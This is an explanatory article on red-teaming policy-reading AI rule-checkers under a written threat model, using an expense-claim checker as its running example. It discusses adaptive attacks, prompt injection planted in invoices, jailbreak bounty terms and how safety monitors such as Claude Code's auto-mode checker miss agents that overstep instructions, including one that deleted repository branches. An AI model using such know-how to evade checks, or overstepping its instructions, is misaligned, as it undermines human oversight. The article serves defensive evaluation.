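# Testing AI rule-checkers against deliberate attack under a stated threat model

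## What rule-checking AI systems do and why ordinary accuracy tests are not enough

A rule-checker is an AI system that reads written rules and a case, and returns a verdict on whether the case breaks the rules. The case may be a message, a document, a conversation or an action that another program proposes to take, plus any context the operator supplies. Some rule-checkers also list the rules that the case breaks, which is harder because the list can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines this harder task for a policy of K rules, P = {r₁, …, r_K}. Given the policy and a conversation, the checker must return the numbers of the rules that the conversation violates, a subset of {1, …, K}. An empty subset means that the conversation complies.

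A checker's verdict is correct if it matches the reference answer, which is the verdict that qualified human adjudicators give. Its errors are either false passes, where it lets through a case that breaks a rule, or false blocks, where it stops a case that complies. The usual test is to run the checker on a sample of ordinary cases and count how often it agrees with the reference answers. This is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't measure how the checker performs when people deliberately try to get a wrong verdict.

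### An expense checker with twelve rules

Consider a company that pays back what its employees spend on business. An employee files a claim with the amount, the date, the supplier, a receipt and a few sentences of explanation. An AI checker reads the claim alongside the company's twelve-rule spending policy. If the claim passes, the company pays it without further review. If the checker blocks it, the claim goes back to the employee with the numbers of the rules it breaks, and the employee may correct and resubmit it or ask a finance officer to look. Three of the twelve rules read as follows:

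- **Rule 2.** Every expense must serve a business purpose, which the claimant states in the claim.
- **Rule 5.** Any single expense above $75 needs an itemised receipt.
- **Rule 8.** The company does not pay for alcohol, except at a meal with a client whom the claim names.

Most claimants only want their money back, though some break a rule by accident. A few want the company to pay for something they know the policy forbids, and they succeed if their non-compliant claim passes.

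Even three rules take some care to apply. A $90 dinner with a bottle of wine complies if the claim names the client, states the purpose and includes an itemised receipt. The same dinner breaks Rule 8 if the claim doesn't name the client. A checker that rejects every claim containing the word "wine" will get the first case wrong. Zhang and colleagues distinguish exceptions, which allow what would otherwise be a violation, from conditional rules, which add a requirement when a condition is met. Rule 8 contains an exception, and Rule 5 is conditional on the amount.

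### Two designs

The older design is a classifier with a fixed list of harm categories. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the acceptable ones from the rest. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, so it has to infer the policy from what the examples under each label have in common. It fits the definition of a rule-checker only loosely, because only the human labellers read the rules. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier for chatbot conversations, works with 14 fixed categories. An operator can exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). If the expense checker worked this way and the company lowered the threshold in Rule 5 from $75 to $50, someone would have to relabel the examples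 and retrain the classifier.

The newer design reads the policy together with each case, so if the company edits one line of Rule 5, the checker applies the new threshold to the next claim. This is useful because nobody can list all the rules in advance, and they change faster than anyone can retrain a model. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gives three examples of systems that need rule-checking: a human-resources chatbot that must not discriminate in hiring, a financial adviser that must include regulatory disclaimers, and a school platform that must filter material by age.

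The same behaviour can also break one organisation's rules and comply with another's. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) whose request, action and outcome stay the same while the policy changes. In the paper's tests on user-written rules, a fixed-category model found 2.25% of the violations, against 68.91% for a model that reads the policy. The fixed-category model may still be good at detecting the harms on its list, but some of the rules in the test set are of the type "never use emojis", which no list of harms covers.

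OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which also need more time and computing power. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower model should examine.

Including a policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgement follows it, as *SingGuard* (2026) warns. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting from the policy only the rules that a case violated, so that the case now complied. One specialised policy-reading checker changed its verdict accordingly in only 36% of cases. Such a checker seems to rely on a learned impression of what bad cases generally look like instead of on the rules. This matters for security because an attacker can exploit whatever the checker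 actually responds to.

### What a wrong verdict costs

The harm each error does depends on where the checker sits. Chatbot operators place checkers before the model, to read users' requests, and after it, to read the model's answers. Anthropic does both with a system built mainly to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A false pass there could contribute to very serious harm. A false block means that someone with an innocent chemistry question gets a refusal, which is a small harm to one person but adds up across many users. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. The January 2026 version reduced these increases to 0.05% and roughly 1%. Delay also matters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers checkers for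 images, points out that an upload or release often has to wait for the checker, so an accurate but slow one may be of no practical use.

The balance between false passes and false blocks is different when a checker reviews an agent's actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a checker examines the riskier actions using more than twenty default block rules and a narrow set of exceptions. A false pass can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. A false block does less harm because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the setback as "a single retry", with a person taking over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

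The same article shows that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. When Anthropic added a slower second stage to recheck the actions the filter had flagged, wrongly blocked ordinary actions fell to 0.4%, but the share of the 52 oversteps that were missed rose to 17%. Measured only by overall accuracy on ordinary traffic, the change would have looked like an almost pure improvement.

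In a compliance office, a false pass costs money, and the loss may recur the next month. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 investigated cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found a median loss of $104,000 and a typical duration of 12 months before detection. These figures cover all fraud by people against their own employers, including bribery and falsified accounts, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a false pass on one dinner. The duration is more useful because it suggests how long a scheme can continue once it works.

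A false block delays an honest employee's reimbursement and takes up a finance officer's time. Even a low rate of false blocks affects many claims when volume is high. The Decoder's *AI fuels a new wave of fake receipts, according to SAP Concur* reports that SAP Concur, a large provider of expense software, performs more than 80 million compliance reviews a month. At 80 million reviews, a checker that wrongly blocked 0.4% would produce 320,000 false blocks a month.

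### Why accuracy on ordinary cases says little about an attacker

Accuracy is an average over the cases that happen to arrive. Write D for the distribution of ordinary cases, f(x) for the checker's verdict on case x and y(x) for the reference answer. Then

accuracy = Pr(f(x) = y(x)), with x drawn from D.

An attacker searches for a single x, rather than drawing one from D, that brings the desired payment and for which y(x) is "breaks a rule" but f(x) is "pass". Accuracy reflects how often the checker errs on ordinary claims, while the attacker's chance of success depends on whether such an x exists and how hard it is to find.

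Suppose, for illustration, that the company tests its checker on 1,000 past claims, of which 180 break a rule. That proportion is realistic. According to SAP Concur data in Al Bawaba's *AI-generated receipts*, 15–20% of expense reports contain non-compliant spending, mostly because of honest mistakes such as duplicate entries. The checker wrongly passes 9 of the 180 and wrongly blocks 8 of the other 820. Its accuracy is 98.3%, and its false pass rate is 5%.

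Suppose that all nine false passes involve foreign receipts, because the checker compares the printed number with $75 without converting the currency. An employee who notices this has a close to 100% chance of getting such an expense past Rule 5. The 5% was an average over people who were not trying to get past the checker. If the sample had contained no foreign receipts, the measured accuracy would have been even higher, even though the checker had the same flaw.

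There is some evidence that people who cheat on expenses do choose their cases. Accounting Today's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026) reports that AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software, flagged 1,471 AI-generated fake receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. AppZen's chief technology officer, quoted in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, describes such fakes as "deliberately sized to slip under most companies' auto-approval thresholds". AppZen benefits if the problem looks large, and it can count only the fakes its software flags. The officer also says that fake receipts remain an extremely small share of all receipts. If deliberate fakes are so rare, a random sample of a thousand receipts may contain few or none, and a company can learn almost nothing from a good score on that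 sample about how well its checker catches them.

Anthropic's later figures for auto mode show how much a checker's test results depend on who wrote the test cases. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the checker blocked 89%. This is good evidence that the checker does better than people who click through prompts, but weak evidence about how it handles attackers, because the commands were meant to be recognisably dangerous.

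In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research built attacks designed to find the checker's failures. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cautions against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Likewise, a miss rate on real traffic can't be used to estimate the miss rate under attack. The 7% is lower than the 11% missed in the first exercise, but the two exercises used different material, so the difference does not show that the checker handles attacks better than ordinary dangerous actions.

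### From spam filters to language models

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2004. At a spam conference that January, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and others studied filters that give each word a weight and sum them. A spammer can beat such a filter by adding "good words", which bring the total below the threshold without changing the advertisement.

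Between 2012 and 2014, work by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and others showed that this sort of manipulation also works on more complex classifiers. As late as 2013, many researchers had hoped such classifiers would resist it. The attacks in this work on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output changes as each pixel changes. An attacker can change the verdict by shifting many pixels very slightly in the most damaging direction, while the picture looks the same to a person.

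Researchers then developed defences, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke those published at leading conferences. A typical defence withstood existing attacks but failed against one designed with that defence in mind. Cryptographers have long guarded against this by assuming that the adversary knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power.

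Researchers working on language models then partly forgot this lesson. Automated attacks on image classifiers took little computation, but text is harder to attack automatically because words do not vary continuously and a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known automated method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people still routinely do better by trial and error, but they are expensive to hire. Many researchers have therefore tested their defences on collections of old attacks, a practice that Nasr and colleagues consider worse than the state of the field a decade earlier. Developers of defences acknowledge the underlying problem too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's January system, states that adversaries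 typically find new ways around defences that used to work.

An attack from such a collection is a static attack, meaning that it is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the system's verdicts. An adaptive attack is designed or revised to counter the particular system under test. In a static test of the expense checker, the tester might submit fifty doctored claims from last year, once each, and count how many pass. An adaptive tester may begin with the same fifty, but then studies which claims the checker blocked and which rules it cited, guesses what it overlooked, and revises the claims until one passes or the budget runs out.

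Static tests take little effort to run and are repeatable, so they are useful for comparing two versions of a checker. But when few attacks succeed, the checker may be robust, or its developers may only have prepared it for those fifty claims. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. A dishonest claimant can adapt in a modest way without special training, because the company returns each blocked claim with the numbers of the rules it breaks and an invitation to try again.

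## Writing the threat model

The damage such a claimant can do depends on how often they may resubmit, what the company tells them after each block and how much money is at stake. A tester settles these points in a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and limits, and what counts as success. The tester should write it before testing starts, because the result means little without it. An attack success rate of 5% could come from single attempts by bored employees or from a month's work by specialists.

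Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that research on attacking language models has the wrong priorities. They want tests to use clear product specifications rather than abstract ethical principles, and attackers who resemble real ones. A rule-checker's written policy already provides the specification, but defining realistic attackers takes more work.

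### What the checker protects, and from whom

To test a system against a policy, the policy's rules for people must be rewritten as requirements on the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends doing this and listing the threat actors and assumptions for each requirement. For example, "Users are not allowed to do this" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to do this". Rule 8 forbids employees to claim for alcohol outside client meals, so the matching requirement is that the system must prevent employees from getting such claims paid.

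The tester also has to decide which parts of the process count as the system under test. Suppose the company audits one paid claim in twenty. An attack that gets past the checker has a 5% chance of being caught later, and only a test of the whole payment process would take this into account. A company that wants to know whether a new checker is better than the old one should test the checker alone, because the audits would make the difference harder to measure. Either way, the threat model should identify the exact model, policy text and settings, since changing any of them produces a different system.

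The obvious attacker is the claimant, who writes the case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, separates direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants text in something the system will read. A hotel that hides a sentence in its invoices would be an indirect attacker, and the employee who forwards the invoice may not know. This attack needs a different test because the hotel can write to the invoice but not to the claimant's explanation, and it never sees a verdict, so it can't easily adapt its attack.

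Testing a checker won't reveal abuse by someone who can edit its rules. If an administrator adds an exception to Rule 8 for "team morale", a checker that then approves a bottle of wine has applied the policy correctly. Restricting who can edit the policy and logging changes to it deal with this problem better. When a checker reviews an AI agent's actions, the attacker may be the agent.

Each of these attackers should have a separate threat model, because a single success rate across claimants, hotels and administrators would combine problems that have no common fix.

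Most claimants who cheat want a false pass. Other attackers want a false block. If a checker reviews posts along with their replies, for example, someone might write a reply designed to get a rival's compliant post removed. Others only want to learn where the boundary between a pass and a block lies. They may submit a series of slightly different cases, some of them compliant, and use or sell what they learn. For these attackers, the tester can't just count wrong verdicts, because the attacker may gain from correct ones. A better measure is how well the attacker can predict the checker's verdicts on new cases after a given number of submissions.

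In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an attack that forces a wrong verdict is an integrity violation, and stealing a system's hidden instructions or other confidential details is a privacy compromise. The taxonomy also includes availability attacks, which stop other people from using the system. A company whose employees depend on quick reimbursement may well care about those too, but testing for them requires a load test rather than a set of doctored claims.

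### Access, knowledge and budget

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
- **Black-box with scores.** The attacker can submit any input and receives the scores or probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outputs.
- **Black-box, output only.** The attacker can submit any input but receives only the final text or verdict, with no measure of confidence.

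Scores help an attacker see whether a failed attempt came close. If an edit lowers the checker's estimated probability of a violation from 0.93 to 0.71, the checker still blocks the claim, but the attacker learns that more edits of that kind may work. An attacker who receives only verdicts would see both versions blocked and wouldn't know that the edit had helped.

The expense checker falls between the two black-box levels. It gives no scores, but it returns a blocked claim with the numbers of the rules it breaks. With twelve rules, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists, compared with two possible values for a bare verdict. A claimant whose edit reduces the broken rules from two to one knows that the edit worked, so "verdict only" would understate what the claimant learns. The company could return less detail. Vassilev and colleagues include limits on output detail and on the number of queries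 among the possible defences, but add that such limits may interfere with legitimate use. Without the rule numbers, honest employees would no longer know what to correct.

Knowledge needs its own field, because an attacker can know a lot about a system without being able to query it. In the NIST taxonomy, "white-box" means full knowledge of the system, "black-box" means little or none, and "gray-box" covers the range between them. An employee has read all twelve rules, since the company publishes them, but doesn't know which model applies them or what instructions accompany the policy. The employee therefore has gray-box knowledge but roughly black-box access. If blocked cases come back with reasons, the tester should assume that attackers know most of the policy, even if the company keeps it private.

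The attacker's budget covers attempts, money, time and accounts. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep misuse of an AI assistant low. They consider a novice attacker who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

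Account bans are awkward to include in a test because testers who keep getting banned spend less of their time attacking. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting testers keep their accounts, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty depends on how hard a separate team finds it to get a new account after a ban.

An employee has only one account with the expense system, so if a finance officer takes over after five blocked submissions of the same expense, the attacker has five attempts. The money at stake gives a rough idea of how much time to allow. A fake receipt of about $100, the average in AppZen's figures, is worth two and a half hours' pay at $40 an hour. But an employee who finds a method that works can use it again. Two such claims a month for twelve months, the typical duration of the frauds in the ACFE study, would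 bring in $2,400, or sixty hours' pay. An afternoon of testing would therefore show little about what that employee could do.

### The boundary between policy and case

To establish which inputs the attacker can write to, the tester lists every piece of text the checker reads and everyone who can alter it. For an expense-claim checker, the finance department writes the policy, and the claimant supplies the amount, the date, the supplier's name and the explanation. The supplier writes the receipt, but the claimant can also alter it, because the claimant uploads the picture and could change it first. If any employee can add a client to the company's records, the claimant can alter the client list too.

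Between the policy and the case lies the trust boundary. Text on the trusted side may instruct the checker, while text on the untrusted side is only material for it to judge. Feng and colleagues build this boundary into the input of AdaGuard, their policy-reading checker for AI agents. Given a policy p and a record of events c, the checker receives

x = Encode(p, c).

Encode puts the policy in the system instruction, the part of the input the operator controls, and the record in a marked, untrusted region. The checker should treat any instructions in the record as evidence about the case. Encode also leaves out reference answers and labels that show where a case came from. This precaution is useful in any test because such labels can reveal the answer.

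Feng and colleagues add that they assess what the agent did, so a malicious instruction in the record doesn't count against an agent that ignored it. Expense claims should get the same treatment. If a hotel invoice contains a sentence addressed to software and the expense is otherwise in order, the correct verdict is "pass", unless the policy forbids such sentences. A checker that blocks every such invoice makes false blocks, which anyone who can write on an invoice could exploit.

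Marking the boundary around untrusted text does not enforce it, because the markers are part of the text that the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare it to the flaw behind decades-old attacks on databases. The threat model should therefore record where the designers meant the boundary to lie, and testers should check whether it holds.

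### A disguised violation must still be a violation

An attack succeeds only if the altered case still breaks a rule and still gets the attacker what they wanted. Changes that make a case comply with the rules are not attacks, even though an employee can use them to get almost any expense claim past the checker. For example, the employee could remove the wine from the claim and pay for it personally, or add the name of a client who really was at the table.

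Testers of chatbots face a similar problem when an answer gets past the safeguards but is too garbled to use. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. Attacks on an expense-claim checker can be graded by the amount of money gained. An employee who wanted $400 and gets $60 has achieved at most 15% of the goal, and none of it if the $60 claim complies with the policy.

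The limit is harder to apply when the attacker lies. Suppose an employee names a client who wasn't at the dinner. The claim breaks Rule 8 given what happened, but its contents comply, so even a perfect reader of the claim would pass it. Feng and colleagues define the correct answer by the record, so a case violates a rule only if c supports a violation. This makes the scoring fair, because it penalizes only errors that the checker could have avoided. It also helps whoever sells the checker, because the results leave out some of the most profitable lies, even though the company loses just as much money to them. A reasonable compromise is to count only violations that the case material reveals, list undetectable lies as out of scope, and state which other control should catch them. For false client names, this might be a comparison with the employee's calendar.

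### The formal version

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reduce a threat model to three components:

M = (s, D, C).

This threat model was written for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. Let P be a harmful request and R the chatbot's response. The success criterion s(R; P) equals 1 if the response really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over the requests that attackers might want fulfilled. C is the set of conditions, which covers the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

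Chouldechova and colleagues call s an "oracle" because it always gives the true answer. If a company policy determines what is undesirable, s is what an expert would decide when applying that policy. Testers generally can't consult s, so they rely on a grader, a person or program that is often wrong. They also can't try every request in D, so they use a finite set.

The definition of s needs one change for a rule-checker. A jailbreak test compares the response with the original request P, so any wrapping that the attacker added to the request drops out of the comparison. With a rule-checker, the wrapping becomes part of the case and can change the right answer. Let x be the claim that the attacker wants paid, x′ the altered version, f(x′) the checker's verdict and y(x′) the reference answer. For an attacker who wants a false pass, s(x, x′) = 1 if all of these hold, and 0 otherwise:

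- f(x′) = "pass";
- y(x′) = "breaks a rule";
- x′ brings the attacker the payment sought in x.

The payment log records whether the checker passed the claim and how much money it released. Qualified adjudicators must decide whether the validity limit, which is the condition on y(x′), is met. In a test of a rule-checker, most grading errors are likely to occur in that decision.

D is the distribution of non-compliant expenses that dishonest employees want paid. Past violations are a poor substitute, because most were honest mistakes. The choice of D can change the result a lot, even when the checker stays the same. Suppose attacks succeed on 60% of goals under Rule 8 and 10% of goals under Rule 5. The attack success rate is 35% if the goals are split equally between the two rules, and 50% if four in five concern Rule 8. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical study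 that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

C contains the fields for access, knowledge, writable inputs and budget. It should also state whether attackers develop their attacks on the checker itself or on another model and then transfer them to the checker. An employee limited to five submissions can give the twelve rules to a public chatbot and test attacks there as often as they like, so the limit doesn't cap their total attempts.

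A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety. Mistakes in real threat models tend to be less obvious. For example, a tester might count an attack as successful whenever the checker no longer lists Rule 8 as broken, even if it still blocks the claim under Rule 2.

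### How strong should the attacker be?

Testers disagree most about C. Nasr and colleagues assume, as cryptographers do, that the adversary is well informed and has ample computing power, an assumption they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs's work of 1883. They want to find out whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. If an attack fails only because the tester ran out of money, the result reflects the tester's budget more than the defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems, such as ciphers, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. But they don't consider a defence secure on those grounds if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in 24 hours.

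Clymer and colleagues think that adding a day's work for an attacker may matter a great deal, because many people won't bother to get around the safeguards if doing so takes longer than the AI's help would save. Their testers therefore work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of causing harm grows with time, and how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer uses the testers' results to adjust the first estimate for the delay that safeguards cause, then combines it with the second to get the expected harm.

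A simplified version for expenses shows how the approaches differ. Suppose that fifty employees would consider cheating. Forty would give up after an hour, nine would spend a day on it, and one would spend sixty hours. Testers find that the chance of getting a false claim paid is 5% after an hour, 30% after a day and 90% after sixty hours. The expected number of employees who succeed is

40 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.90 = 5.6.

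The company then improves its checker. The chance falls to 1% after an hour and 10% after a day, but it is still 90% after sixty hours. The expected number falls by about 60%, to 2.2. A test with unlimited resources would miss this reduction because it would find the checker broken both before and after the improvement.

But the calculation assumes that every employee starts from nothing. If the one who spent sixty hours tells the others, all fifty have a 90% chance of success, and the expected number who succeed is 45. The effort of finding an attack deters only the person who has to find it. This seems to be the best argument for testing with a strong attacker even when most real attackers are weak.

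Clymer and colleagues anticipate the problem. Their testers keep searching for weaknesses after the system's release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer commits to fixing them before the estimated risk reaches a threshold. The testers must also be more competent on average than the novices they represent and have comparable or better resources. But the estimate holds only while the developer keeps paying for the search. It also relies on experts' judgements of how much effort attackers will make, which are hard to check. Vassilev and colleagues warn more generally that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

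A full-knowledge test shows whether a determined and well-equipped person could break the checker. A realistic-budget test helps estimate how much the company will lose to its actual employees, which it needs to know to decide how many paid claims to audit. For expenses, the realistic-budget test should therefore come first, with a small full-knowledge test to show how bad things could get. For a checker that blocks help with biological weapons, the full-knowledge result should matter most, because a single false pass could be disastrous.

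### Bounty terms as threat models

Companies that pay outsiders to find weaknesses have to define precisely which findings qualify, because people will argue about who should be paid. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. One category covers third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Jailbreaks are out of scope, and the announcement specifically excludes those that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find.

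The 50% rule filters out flukes, which is useful because a language model can respond differently to the same input. But it also excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page doesn't need to hijack half the agents that read it. The rule would suit the expense checker even less, because the company pays as soon as a claim passes once.

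OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets a narrower task. Testers must find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The clean-chat condition seems to exclude attacks that depend on a long preparatory conversation. The programme covers only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, accepts only vetted testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and offers $25,000 to the first who succeeds.

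About eight months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required answers to ten questions and offered a separate $10,000 to the first team that got all ten with several prompts. The 2026 terms drop that prize, though both programmes allow smaller awards for partial wins. Even if nobody wins a bounty for a single prompt, five different prompts might still produce the five answers, and a real attacker wouldn't care how many it took. In July, OpenAI (2026) also made the programme permanent, raised the reward to $50,000 and announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July.

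### A threat model for the expense checker

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | The checker alone, with its current model, settings and twelve-rule policy |
| Requirement | An employee who seeks payment for an expense that breaks the policy must not get a pass |
| Attacker | One employee, who writes the claim and works alone |
| Goal | A false pass |
| Distribution of goals (D) | Expenses of $20 to $500 that break at least one rule, in the proportions that auditors found among last year's deliberate violations |
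| Success (s) | The checker passes the claim at least once within the budget; adjudicators who see the same material find that it still breaks a rule; the payment is at least 80% of the sum sought |
| Access | Verdicts, plus the numbers of the broken rules after each block; no scores or internals |
| Knowledge | The full policy; not the model's identity or its other instructions |
| Inputs the attacker can write to | Amount, date, supplier, explanation, client's name, receipt image |
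| Trusted inputs | Policy text, exchange rates, and a client list that only the finance department can edit |
| Budget | Five submissions per expense; sixty hours and $200 in total; one account; unlimited practice on public chatbots |
| Out of scope | Lies that the claim material can't reveal (calendar checks); edits to the policy (access controls); break-ins (IT security); text planted by suppliers (separate threat model); attempts to overload the checker (load test) |
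| Additional strong-attacker test | For twenty goals, a specialist gets the checker's instructions, scores and unlimited submissions; the tester reports the result separately |
| Review | Every six months, and whenever the model, the policy or the feedback to claimants changes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. There is no special reason to set the share of the payment at 80%, but a tester who fixes the figure in advance can't adjust it after seeing the results. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new attacks can weaken safeguards that were once good enough, but the six-month interval for an expense checker is a guess.

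### Three vague threat models

The claim "The checker is robust against malicious users" is too vague for any test result to settle. "Malicious users" could mean claimants or suppliers, and they could be seeking false passes or false blocks. The claim also sets no limit on attempts, so one person could call it true after ten failed attempts and another could call it false after a single success in ten thousand.

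The sentence "We tested the checker against 500 known attacks" gives the number of attacks but not the kind of attacker they represent. The attacks may come from people trying to get a chatbot to write malware, who have little in common with an employee trying to claim $100 for a private dinner. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the testers revised the attacks that failed, and whether anyone checked that the altered claims still broke a rule.

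The sentence "A black-box attacker tries to get non-compliant claims approved" names a goal but is too vague to be a threat model, although many readers would accept it as one. "Black-box" means limited knowledge in the NIST taxonomy, but limited access, with or without scores, in the scheme that Nasr and colleagues use. The writer still has to specify whether the attacker has read the twelve rules, how many times they may submit, and whether a dinner with an invented client counts as non-compliant.

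## Settling the right answer and measuring errors without an attacker

A threat model can deal with the invented client by excluding lies that the claim doesn't reveal. Other claims have no clear verdict even when they are entirely true. Suppose an employee claims for a dinner with wine and names the guest, who works for a prospective customer. Rule 8 allows alcohol at a meal with a client, but the policy doesn't define "client". If the checker passes this claim, one finance officer may call the verdict a false pass and another may call it correct. Until someone settles the reference answer, a tester can't say whether an attack that produced this claim succeeded.

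Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which Junjie Chu and others wrote to compare jailbreaks. Complying with any of the prompts was supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and would not have broken it for two.

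Much of the trouble came from the wording of the prompts. Several begin with "Can you", so a chatbot could truthfully answer that it can help without producing anything forbidden. OpenAI's policy banned campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", which may leave generic scripts for phoning voters within the rules. In the sample answers, Meta's Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Yet Chu's team had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took them as a sign that attacks worked despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

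The split into one, seven and two is one team's judgment, and others might classify a prompt or two differently. But a success rate is hard to interpret if most of the goals are borderline.

### Adjudicators and their agreement

At least two people who know the policy should judge each case independently. They should see the same material as the checker, but not its verdict. They also shouldn't know which claims the tester has altered, because someone who knows a claim is an attack will probably look harder for a violation. An altered claim needs its own reference answer.

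Each adjudicator records a verdict, the numbers of any broken rules and a sentence or two of reasons. The reasons show whether a disagreement is about the facts or about the rule. They also reveal false agreement, where two people block the same claim under different rules. The tester should store the policy text with each answer. OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times since Chu's study, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to use an old version to judge the prompts fairly.

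The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two adjudicators give the same verdict. This can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share that would be expected if each adjudicator gave verdicts at random but kept to their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that adjudicators A and B judge 50 claims:

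| | B: breaks a rule | B: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks a rule | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| A: complies | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

They agree on 40 claims, so pₒ = 0.80. A finds a violation in 52% of claims and B in 48%, which gives

pₑ = 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.50

and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. Suppose A and B both find 38 claims compliant, both find 2 in violation, and disagree on the other ten, with each marking five of them as violations. They again agree on 80% of claims, but pₑ rises to 0.76 and kappa falls to 0.17. They now agree almost entirely on claims that obviously comply, and rarely on which claims are violations. A tester should publish the table of counts along with kappa, and avoid comparing kappa from a test set that is half violations with kappa from ordinary traffic.

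Kappa is also worth computing separately for each rule. If agreement is high on Rule 5 and low on Rule 8, the company should probably rewrite Rule 8 before it blames the checker. High agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, though, because two finance officers trained by the same manager may share a misreading.

### Disputed cases

Adjudicators who disagree should compare their reasons. Sometimes one has overlooked a line on the receipt and corrects the verdict. If they still disagree about what the rule means, as they might over the prospective customer, the tester labels the case "disputed" and leaves it out of the attack success rate.

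This can change the result a lot. Suppose a tester submits 50 altered claims and the checker passes 12, an apparent success rate of 24%. The adjudicators find that 38 of the 50 break a rule, 4 comply and 8 are disputed. Of the 12 that passed, 5 break a rule, 2 comply and 5 are disputed. The success rate is then 5 out of 38, or 13%. Counting every disputed claim as a violation would raise it to 10 out of 46, or 22%.

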